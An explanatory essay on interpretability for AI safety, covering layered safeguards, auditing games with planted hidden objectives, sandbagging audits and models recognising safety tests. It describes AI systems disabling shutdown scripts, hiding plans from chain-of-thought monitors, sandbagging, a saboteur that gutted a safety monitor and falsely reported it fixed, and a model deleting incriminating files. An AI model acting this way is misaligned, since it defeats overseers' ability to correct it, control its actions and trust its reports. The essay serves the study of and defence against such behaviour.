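Developers can use interpretability to monitor models cheaply. A company can't afford a check that doubles the price of every answer, but a linear probe costs very little. When the probe flags something, the company can run a slower check, such as having a second AI read the chain of thought. Nanda warned that his team's probes might not keep their near-perfect scores, because attackers had had little chance to try to fool them.

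Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, for example by changing a model's internal activity so that it doesn't think it is being tested. It can help explain alarming incidents too. In one demonstration, a model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

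They solved that case without looking at the model's internals. Nanda found this slightly embarrassing for his field, and it supports Segerie's view that simpler methods often suffice. Nanda answers that a safety team should use whatever works, and that interpretability researchers are good at such detective work even when they don't need their special tools.

### How much several weak safeguards add up to

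Nanda compares his portfolio to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three safeguards each miss 30% of dangerous actions and fail independently, all three miss:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

Real safeguards may share a weakness. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of cases a common cause defeats every safeguard, and that in the other cases each one independently misses a fraction *q*. With *n* safeguards, the share that gets past them all is:

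M = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If *c* is 10% and each safeguard still misses 30% overall, *q* must be about 22%. Together, three safeguards then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, which is four times as much as three independent safeguards would miss.

| Number of safeguards | Missed if they fail independently | Missed if a common cause defeats all of them in 10% of cases | Missed if they all fail in the same cases |
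|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% | 30% |

The last column illustrates a point from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail. If every technique fails under exactly the same conditions, using several provides no more protection than using one.

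In the column with a common cause, adding more safeguards of the same kind soon stops helping much, because they can never bring the total below 10%. A fourth safeguard whose failures are unrelated to theirs would lower the total from 11% to 6.6%, even if it missed 60% of cases, twice as many as each of the others. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower it only to 10.2%. This is the best argument for Nanda's position. He wrote that interpretability adds value even when it isn't more accurate than other methods, provided that it gives some signal and its errors differ from theirs.

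There is some evidence that interpretability methods make different errors from other safeguards. Nanda's team found that a jailbroken model often still represented the request as harmful internally, so a probe could detect harmful requests that refusal training had missed.

A capable deceptive system is more worrying than a jailbreak because it could itself cause several safeguards to fail together. Unlike an ordinary fault, a system that knows its developers are watching, and roughly how, can wait for an action that will get past all the safeguards at once. To avoid detection, it can behave well in tests, lie when questioned and leave its plans out of the chain of thought. Nanda expected the chain of thought to remain useful for only another one to three years from mid-2025, partly because models might learn to scheme without writing anything down. He also thought a smart AI might learn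 to arrange its internal computation so that particular interpretability tools couldn't read it.

This is why pessimists discount layers of safeguards. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous actions include 900 ordinary ones and 100 by a system that can evade every safeguard. Three safeguards stop about 890 of the ordinary actions and none of the other 100, so the great majority of the actions that get through are deliberate deception, which pessimists fear most. For a superhuman system, *c*, the share of actions that evade every safeguard, might be 90% instead of 10%. About 90% of its attempts would then succeed, however well the safeguards had worked on weaker models.

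Nanda accepts much of this. He thinks people must refrain from building superintelligence, get help from earlier AI systems in finding better methods, or "roll the dice". But he expects those earlier systems to be much easier to control, though still dangerous. He thinks safeguards that work only on them would justify the investment. He hopes developers who can trust one generation might use it to check the next, but says he doesn't know whether this will work. Yudkowsky's argument about bad plans caught in weak systems directly challenges that hope.

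### Objections from people who agreed with him

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control (designing safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them), agreed with most of Nanda's post. But he thought Nanda relied too much on reading chains of thought, because the most dangerous models might reason in strings of numbers instead of words. He also pointed out that after detecting a scheming model, developers may have to convince other people that it is scheming, and may need to use it safely. He was sceptical that evidence from a model's internals would convince others. He thought interpretability didn't obviously help much with either task, which made it a worse use of researchers' time.

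His first point weakens the hope that a reading of an AI's hidden plan could persuade governments to halt development. Officials can understand a transcript of a model blackmailing someone far more easily than a graph of its internal activity. But a transcript can mislead, as in the shutdown case, where the model's behaviour looked like self-preservation until someone investigated. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that when a model does something suspicious, such as putting a security hole in important monitoring code, developers won't respond properly unless somebody can show what happened and why. The behaviour may get people's attention, and an investigation may then show whether they should be alarmed.

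David Manheim worried about what would happen if Nanda was wrong and interpretability succeeded brilliantly. He thought people who could read a system very well but hadn't solved the rest of alignment would quite plausibly still end up with a dangerously misaligned system. In another comment, he said that even monitoring that worked 99.999% of the time would mean delegating parts of oversight, which could fail in new ways. His objection is about what people would do with a good tool, so making the tool more accurate wouldn't resolve it.

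Another commenter thought Nanda's standard was too strict. The commenter argued that a nearly aligned AI will either help people make its successors more aligned or secretly resist, so developers need only find out whether deception is rising or falling. That is much easier than proving that there is none. But detected deception would also fall if the models were getting better at hiding it.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

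In early December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. But newer models showed signs of scheming and evaluation awareness, so researchers could now study problems that earlier models hadn't had.

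Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal that matters for advanced AI, then a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed time, ideally two weeks, and then they have to test what they found. Researchers the team supervised had worked in roughly this way when they came across features that were active when a model recognised someone or something it knew facts about. To test that interpretation, they changed the features' activity, and the model then made up answers when it should have admitted ignorance, or claimed not to know the answers to simple questions.

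In writing, Nanda's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. The team says it is *not* claiming that such work is useless or should stop, and recommends that the typical additional researcher do something else, which is a judgment of marginal value. The announcement could still easily give the impression that a leading researcher had declared his old field worthless, and Nanda came close to saying so in his talk. He praised Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a very crude change to the model's internal activity had worked, and said with an expletive that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been basically "useless". In context, he meant that those attempts hadn't helped with that problem.

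One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This repeats Ngo's point about electricity and has the same weakness as a guide to spending. But the team itself reported that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which it considered unusually successful, didn't find proxy tasks very helpful until the end of a project.

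### Does the workspace result change his verdict?

In July 2026 Gurnee, Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose result is a good test of Nanda's pessimism. They started from a theory of human consciousness rather than a safety task. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously but shares a small selection of information widely, and people can reason with that selection and talk about it. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

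Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words a model is ready to say, now or later, even if it never says them. At each layer of the network, the model holds a list of numbers, *h*, for each position in the text. The researchers measured how a tiny change in that list would alter the final layer's numbers at the same position and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

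J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer, and *t* and *t′* are positions in the text. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J_ℓ estimates what they would contribute to the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The averaging is meant to remove associations that matter only in one context.

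When the model read fabricated search results, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "injection", though the model didn't necessarily write them. In a model that Gurnee and colleagues had trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick". They also used their theory to change a model's behaviour, by training it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted. Suppressing its internal representations of words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement. This experiment goes further than detection, although teaching a model good principles is easier than removing a motive it has reason to hide.

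Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment that shows both the method's power and a gap in it. While the model was reading Spanish, the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French, and it gave the French word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. Its routine language processing didn't depend on the part of the model that the lens reads, so the lens could also miss harmful behaviour that had become routine.

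Nanda wrote a section of that commentary. He called the research fantastic and reproduced its central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He was convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate steps in their reasoning and that the lens gives partial access to it. He wanted to try the lens when auditing Gemini and expected it to be moderately useful, mostly for suggesting explanations that investigators hadn't thought of.

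Nanda did not expect the lens to "reliably flag everything important going on". It finds only concepts that match a single token, and he expected many false positives. He was also wary of the experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The suppression might have worked partly by making the model less likely to write words such as "eval", which would itself affect its later behaviour. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help in any given investigation, and that basically no existing interpretability technique met a higher standard.

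So Nanda's verdict still holds, though the case for funding the work is stronger than it was in May 2025. The lens can reveal thoughts that a model leaves out of its answers, as a safeguard with different weaknesses should. Nobody yet knows how different its weaknesses are from those of other safeguards. The lens detects what a model is disposed to say, so a system that had learned not to put its plans into words might escape both the lens and a monitor reading its chain of thought. Both safeguards would then fail for the same reason, and adding the lens would help least against the systems that pessimists are most worried about.

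## Anthropic's 2025 test of whether auditors could find a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team secretly plants a fault in an AI model and another team tries to find it. The first team knows what it planted, which provides the ground truth that Nanda said interpretability usually lacks. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he wrote after long discussions with Olah. In his example, one researcher alters an image classifier so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another researcher must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the classifier gets wrong.

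Olah hoped that tools that reliably won such games would also catch dangerous faults nobody had planted. He thought of interpretability as a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf, because developers who found a fault before release could throw the system away and train another. In Hubinger's account, this benefit extends only to systems that aren't actively trying to deceive the tools.

### The planted objective

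In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues played the game with a language model. Companies often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgment and scores the chatbot's answers. If the scores contain systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes 52 such errors that the researchers invented. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

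The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, on made-up documents that described the 52 errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five. The only link between these habits was the documents' claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it never to admit having this objective.

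Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. After some open-ended investigation, Anthropic told every team about one of the 52 habits. The teams had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Marks spoke loosely of such audits taking people "a few days".

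The three teams with weights and data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

### What the auditors learned from behaviour, data and internals

Behavioural tests produced many clues. Auditors who chatted with the model noticed chocolate in a sushi recipe, and when they asked it to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. When some auditors forced its answer to begin with words that sounded like private notes, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. It also revealed more when researchers made it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained to hide the objective only on its own side. But the team that had to rely on behaviour alone didn't find the planted objective.

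The training data was decisive because it included a small set of documents about reward-model errors, which all the winning teams found. They could then read the full list of errors in those documents or question the model about them.

The fastest win used interpretability, and a single researcher found the documents after 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse autoencoder features activated. One feature also responded strongly to the documents about reward-model errors. The researchers were astonished because they seemed to have extracted a secret from the model's internals. Then they tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have had no marginal value in that win, in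 the sense used in the discussion of Segerie.

Interpretability did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for text resembling that recipe returns more recipes. But while the model was writing it, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the ones for cooking. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they were causing the model to add chocolate, which a search of the training data could not have shown.

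The autoencoder had an advantage, however, because its makers had trained it on the planted documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They found one feature that became active when the model exploited several different errors, but it also responded to chemistry terms and other technical writing. They weren't sure it would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the objective. Behavioural methods did worse. In the original study, making the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of attempts, and making it complete a third-person description of itself did so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to almost zero in the new model.

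The original game can't show how much the data and the internals each contributed, because the winning teams had both and the losing team had neither. Anthropic credits the data for the wins and says its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability "provides value for alignment audits in practice".

### What three wins out of four can support

In this test, partial methods found a real hidden objective in a commercial model of the time, even though the model had learned to deny it. None of those methods could have certified the model as safe, but the result is a counterexample to the view that they would find nothing important.

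The test was still an easy case in several ways. People planted the fault and left documents that explained it. Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect a real fault to come with a small, revealing set of training data. The auditors also knew there was something to find and received an example of it. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) suggests that such help matters. In its games, one team trained a harmful version of a model and another had to pick it out from a harmless twin. Effective audits of language models needed some hint about the harmful behaviour.

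Anthropic's game also didn't include any models without a planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Only four teams took part, which is a very small sample. Even if audits succeeded only 37% of the time, all three teams with full access would find the objective in about one game out of 20. To show with 95% confidence that auditors reach the 99.6% detection rate from the earlier example, researchers would need to plant roughly 750 faults and have auditors find every one.

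A pessimist can accept the result and still judge this kind of research insufficient, because item 26 of *AGI Ruin* already assumes that people can catch a bad plan in a weak system. The auditors only had to diagnose the fault, not train a stronger model without it. The model was also far from superhuman. It had learned to keep a secret, but it wasn't predicting what the auditors would try and preparing for it.

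Hubinger told VentureBeat that finding hidden goals "very much remains an open problem". Marks hoped that a developer could one day give a new model to auditors with a proven record. If they found no hidden goal, that would "provide some assurance". The strength of that assurance depends on how hard the faults in their earlier audits were to find.

A much harder auditing game would better test the pessimist's view. The auditors wouldn't know whether the model had a fault, and any fault would have arisen in ordinary training, without documents to explain it. The model would have information about how audits work and would try to defeat them. If auditors still found nearly all the faults with few false alarms, and kept doing so as models became more capable than the auditors, the judgment that the research is insufficient would be much harder to defend. A pessimist who expects a sharp left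 turn could reply that the tools might still fail suddenly in more capable models. But then no experiment on existing models could count against the judgment, and a failed audit of an existing model would only weakly support it.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

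Anthropic says that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to these wins. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game offered, because researchers can run the same investigator many times with and without a tool. But they had also used the Marks game to develop the investigator, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

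*AuditBench*, the 2026 comparison in which behavioural tools did best, had an AI investigator look for 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and inventing citations. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best behavioural tool, which had the model continue passages written by another AI, raised the rate to 58.0%.

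The benefit of interpretability depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They taught some models the behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average change in success from adding an interpretability tool |
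|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

These averages cover five tools, one of which misled the investigator. That tool altered the model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. With this tool, the investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. On the models in the top row, the other four tools raised success by about 11 points on average.

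Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes made a large difference. One model was selectively hostile to AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. Two of the behavioural tools did better still, with 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder provided a good clue, an active feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so some of these failures may be due to the auditor rather than the tool.

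The tools helped least on the models in the bottom row, where none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points and most made the results worse. Stronger training in concealment had removed nearly all the benefit of the tools, as a pessimist would predict. But these models were no more capable than the others, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model becomes cleverer than its auditor.

### Games that include innocent models

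Auditors lost a harder game in December 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities in tests. The auditors received two sandbaggers and three harmless models, without being told how many there were of each. The opposing team could give the harmless models odd habits that might look suspicious.

After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying special prompts and using linear probes, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. They thought there was a 25% chance that one of the real sandbaggers was sandbagging, and *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* reports that they called it "the only model that should be deployed".

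The interpretability tools did somewhat better than the behavioural ones. The probes correctly flagged the other sandbagger on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models, and the auditors didn't know which readings to trust. The AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic, still considered methods that examine a model's internals "significantly more promising" than behavioural ones. That judgment conflicts with the *AuditBench* results, so the better method probably depends on the kind of fault.

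In the next phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. This let them identify the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got three of the five wrong. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer doesn't need that proof to find out what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, even though auditors can't reliably detect it. They caution that the training may work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

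In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter form of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and one researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly, but the saboteurs didn't try to hide. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs so that it could no longer detect deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

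The agent's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The audit examined only the models' behaviour, and it worked well against models that did not try to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues leave it to future work to test models that hide their aims or can tell when they are being tested.

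### How well planted faults stand in for real ones

All these success rates are for faults that researchers planted, and real faults could be easier or harder to find. *AuditBench* cites evidence that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, which would make planted faults easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But researchers design some planted faults specifically to defeat auditors, which ordinary training doesn't do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

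Some planted faults may not be reliably present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models before using them to test a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The new method worked on all seven. An auditor who had failed on one of the other six might have been looking for a fault that was barely present.

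## Safety tests that models recognise as tests

A model can spoil a safety test without hiding a fault. If it behaves well because it classifies the situation as a test, a clean result shows only how it behaves in situations it classifies that way. The developer needs to know how it will behave with customers.

As before, let *r* be the fraction of trials that a model recognises as tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate *a* in those trials and at rate *b* in the others. The testers observe a rate of:

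ra + (1 − r)b

Evaluators want to know *b*, the rate at which a model misbehaves when it sees no sign of a test. If the model recognises 90% of tests (*r*) and never misbehaves in those (*a* = 0), and *b* is 10%, they observe a rate of 1%, a tenth of the true figure. A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along with something it would refuse to do in a real situation.

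### Counting the remarks

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to count how often a model says it suspects a test. That rate rose sharply with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the model made such a remark unprompted 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found a rate of 58% for unambiguous references to testing, against 22% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic had another AI act out awkward situations with the model, and found suspicious remarks or refusals in about 13% of the transcripts. When one simulated user kept voicing a strong political opinion and dropping it as soon as the model replied, Sonnet 4.5 said, "I think you're testing me," and objected that real people don't change their minds like that.

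But a model can recognise a test without saying so. When the Institute explicitly asked Sonnet 4.5 to sort scenarios into tests and real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. It had apparently become more likely to say it suspected a test without getting better at telling tests from real use.

A model's ability to recognise tests is hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and a judge model has to tell which are which. Like Needham and colleagues, it separates conversations from coding jobs. This matters because coding jobs make up 44% of the real records but only 24% of the test records. A judge that called every coding job real and every conversation a test would be right 62% of the time without noticing anything else about them. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* adds that published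 ways of measuring evaluation awareness differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

Anthropic noticed that models rarely do anything harmful in runs where they mention a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that Anthropic cites, reports the same pattern. In some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5, Apollo found that the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo recorded no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12% for comparison models. It couldn't rule out that this was partly because Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests.

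Discarding the runs with such remarks and judging the model on the rest works only if a model that recognises a test always says so. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model to find out whether unspoken recognition was also improving the results.

### How Anthropic found the signals

To find out what training had changed, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity in the model's middle layer. They then gave the same material to an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and to the final one, and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activity had risen between the two. On tests for misaligned behaviour, several of the ten biggest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. One of these made the model more likely to write words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Another responded to machine-generated filler text. A feature for writing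 about AI safety had also become more active.

These increases could have come from the model's own writing, if stating that a scenario looks fake activates the features for fakery. For one set of honeypots, the researchers therefore measured activity only while the model was reading the prompt, and those features still showed some of the largest increases. On ordinary documents, feature activity barely changed.

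They also compared the models' choice of words. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores of two models:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

Setting α = 1 doubles every difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model mentioned tests earlier and more often. It also became suspicious of one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had worked through without comment, which suggests Sonnet 4.5 had a weaker form of the same suspicion.

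### What happened when they suppressed the signals

To test whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose ten features to turn down, including four from the comparison between versions. They added four more directions, taken from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they recorded the model's activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activity after "The following is a real scenario".

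While the model worked through a test, the researchers pushed its activity away from one of these 14 directions at every token. Too weak a push had no effect and too strong a one produced gibberish, so they set the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled answers. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features.

The main test was a set of 100 honeypots. In one, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window gave it the chance to delete the files without leaving a log. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it act harmfully, mostly in 1–5% of the honeypots and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing the random features reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no harmful actions.

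| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, worst result with a signal suppressed | Harmful actions by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 showed none of the misbehaviour that Sonnet 4 had shown on the honeypots. In the worst case, suppression brought back about 73% to 82% of it. On research sabotage, suppression brought back only one or a few cases out of 50, even though the unaltered model had mentioned a test every time. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement on some tests.

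The honeypot result also shows that the clean score proved little. By the rule of three, 100 clean trials put the rate of misbehaviour below about 3%, but the researchers found a rate of 8–9%. That rate is consistent with the clean score if the more than 80 trials in which the model mentioned a test are excluded, because the limit then rises to at least 15%.

They repeated the experiment on 50 longer audits. In one, the model was running a mine and learned that the mine was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 said this looked like a test and declined to go on. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it kept maximising production and called the health effects "a manageable trade-off". Suppressing that feature, or the direction for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, though never beyond the level of Sonnet 4 or Opus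 4.1.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone. Features for deception or secrecy were not among those that had grown, although the company warns that this doesn't rule out deception. It suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing harmful aims of its own. But either behaviour could harm a customer, so a harmless motive doesn't make the test score more accurate.

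### How far to trust the experiment

Changing a network's activity can have effects the researchers don't intend. A direction for fiction might also carry something about ethics, in which case suppressing it would directly weaken the model's principles. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considered it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features seemed to concern good or bad behaviour. The random features are good evidence that disturbing the model isn't enough by itself to make it misbehave. They are a less exact control for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers matched their strength to that of the other features, not to that of the four directions.

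The altered model's answers give mixed evidence about whether the push damaged its reasoning. When it deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss the deletion at all, which is unusual for such cases. Anthropic suggests that the push may have degraded its thinking a little. In another scenario, the model trained a system on private user data but still recognised the rule against doing so, writing that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy".

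Suspicion is also useful outside tests. A model that finds a request suspicious may refuse it whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. Suppressing that suspicion in the laboratory would make the model easier to misuse there, but the model would still be suspicious in real use. If so, the 8–9% figure overstates the danger.

The experiment could also understate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Each run suppressed only one direction, and the model may have recognised tests in other ways that the researchers hadn't found. The 8–9% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on that rate. The result shows that the perfect score depended on something the testers hadn't meant to measure.

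The researchers also ran an unaltered earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the runs in which it didn't mention a test, the activity of the four original features predicted slightly better than chance whether it would behave well. Anthropic stresses that these features don't explain most of the variation, but the result suggests that unspoken recognition plays at least a small part in ordinary behaviour.

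### What each method added to the other

Behavioural tests alone would have shown that Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 100 temptations and that its remarks often revealed it suspected a test, but not how it would act without that suspicion. Researchers with only the internal features would have seen that signals for fakery had grown stronger, without knowing whether this affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic combined the two and learned that a perfect score on one test depended partly on the model recognising the test, while a perfect score on another hardly did.

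This is a better case for interpretability's marginal value than most that Segerie considered. He asked whether a simpler method could do the same job, and here the simpler method itself needed checking. Testers could write more realistic scenarios without looking inside the model, and Anthropic calls the need for them urgent. But testers also have to know whether the new scenarios are realistic enough, and Anthropic proposes repeating the suppression experiment on them. If suppression changes little, testers have some reason to think the scenarios are realistic enough.

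Even together, the two methods did not certify the model. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence in how it behaves in the real world. The company still thought Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems released so far. It based this judgment partly on less obvious test scenarios, which had not aroused suspicion, and on trial use by its staff, in which the model behaved much as it did in tests.

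### Later Claude models

Knowing about the problem soon changed what Anthropic was willing to claim. The company withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a suite of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, although the clean score could have been useful publicity. In a passage that the blogger Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model had often said it suspected a test, so the company didn't trust the suite to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

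Anthropic ran the suppression experiment again on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and later on Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic acknowledged that suspecting a test might just be part of how the model spots misuse, which thezvi thought should not be very hard to check. Suppression also reduced the model's remarks about tests without much affecting its unspoken recognition of them, which gives some support to the objection about missed signals. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne summarises similar findings from Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, where cooperation with misuse rose but deception and power-seeking changed little.

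By June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 was mentioning tests significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but thought the trend worth watching closely.

Measurements of evaluation awareness remain disputed. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than recent models had, although one of Anthropic's own tools indicated the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimates evaluation awareness, partly because some reasoning never appears in the chain of thought. It calls some of the company's verdicts "more confident than the methods warrant", but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

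### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by making a test look like ordinary work. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending with simulated tools. An AI judge then compared Astra's simulated endings with the originals and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

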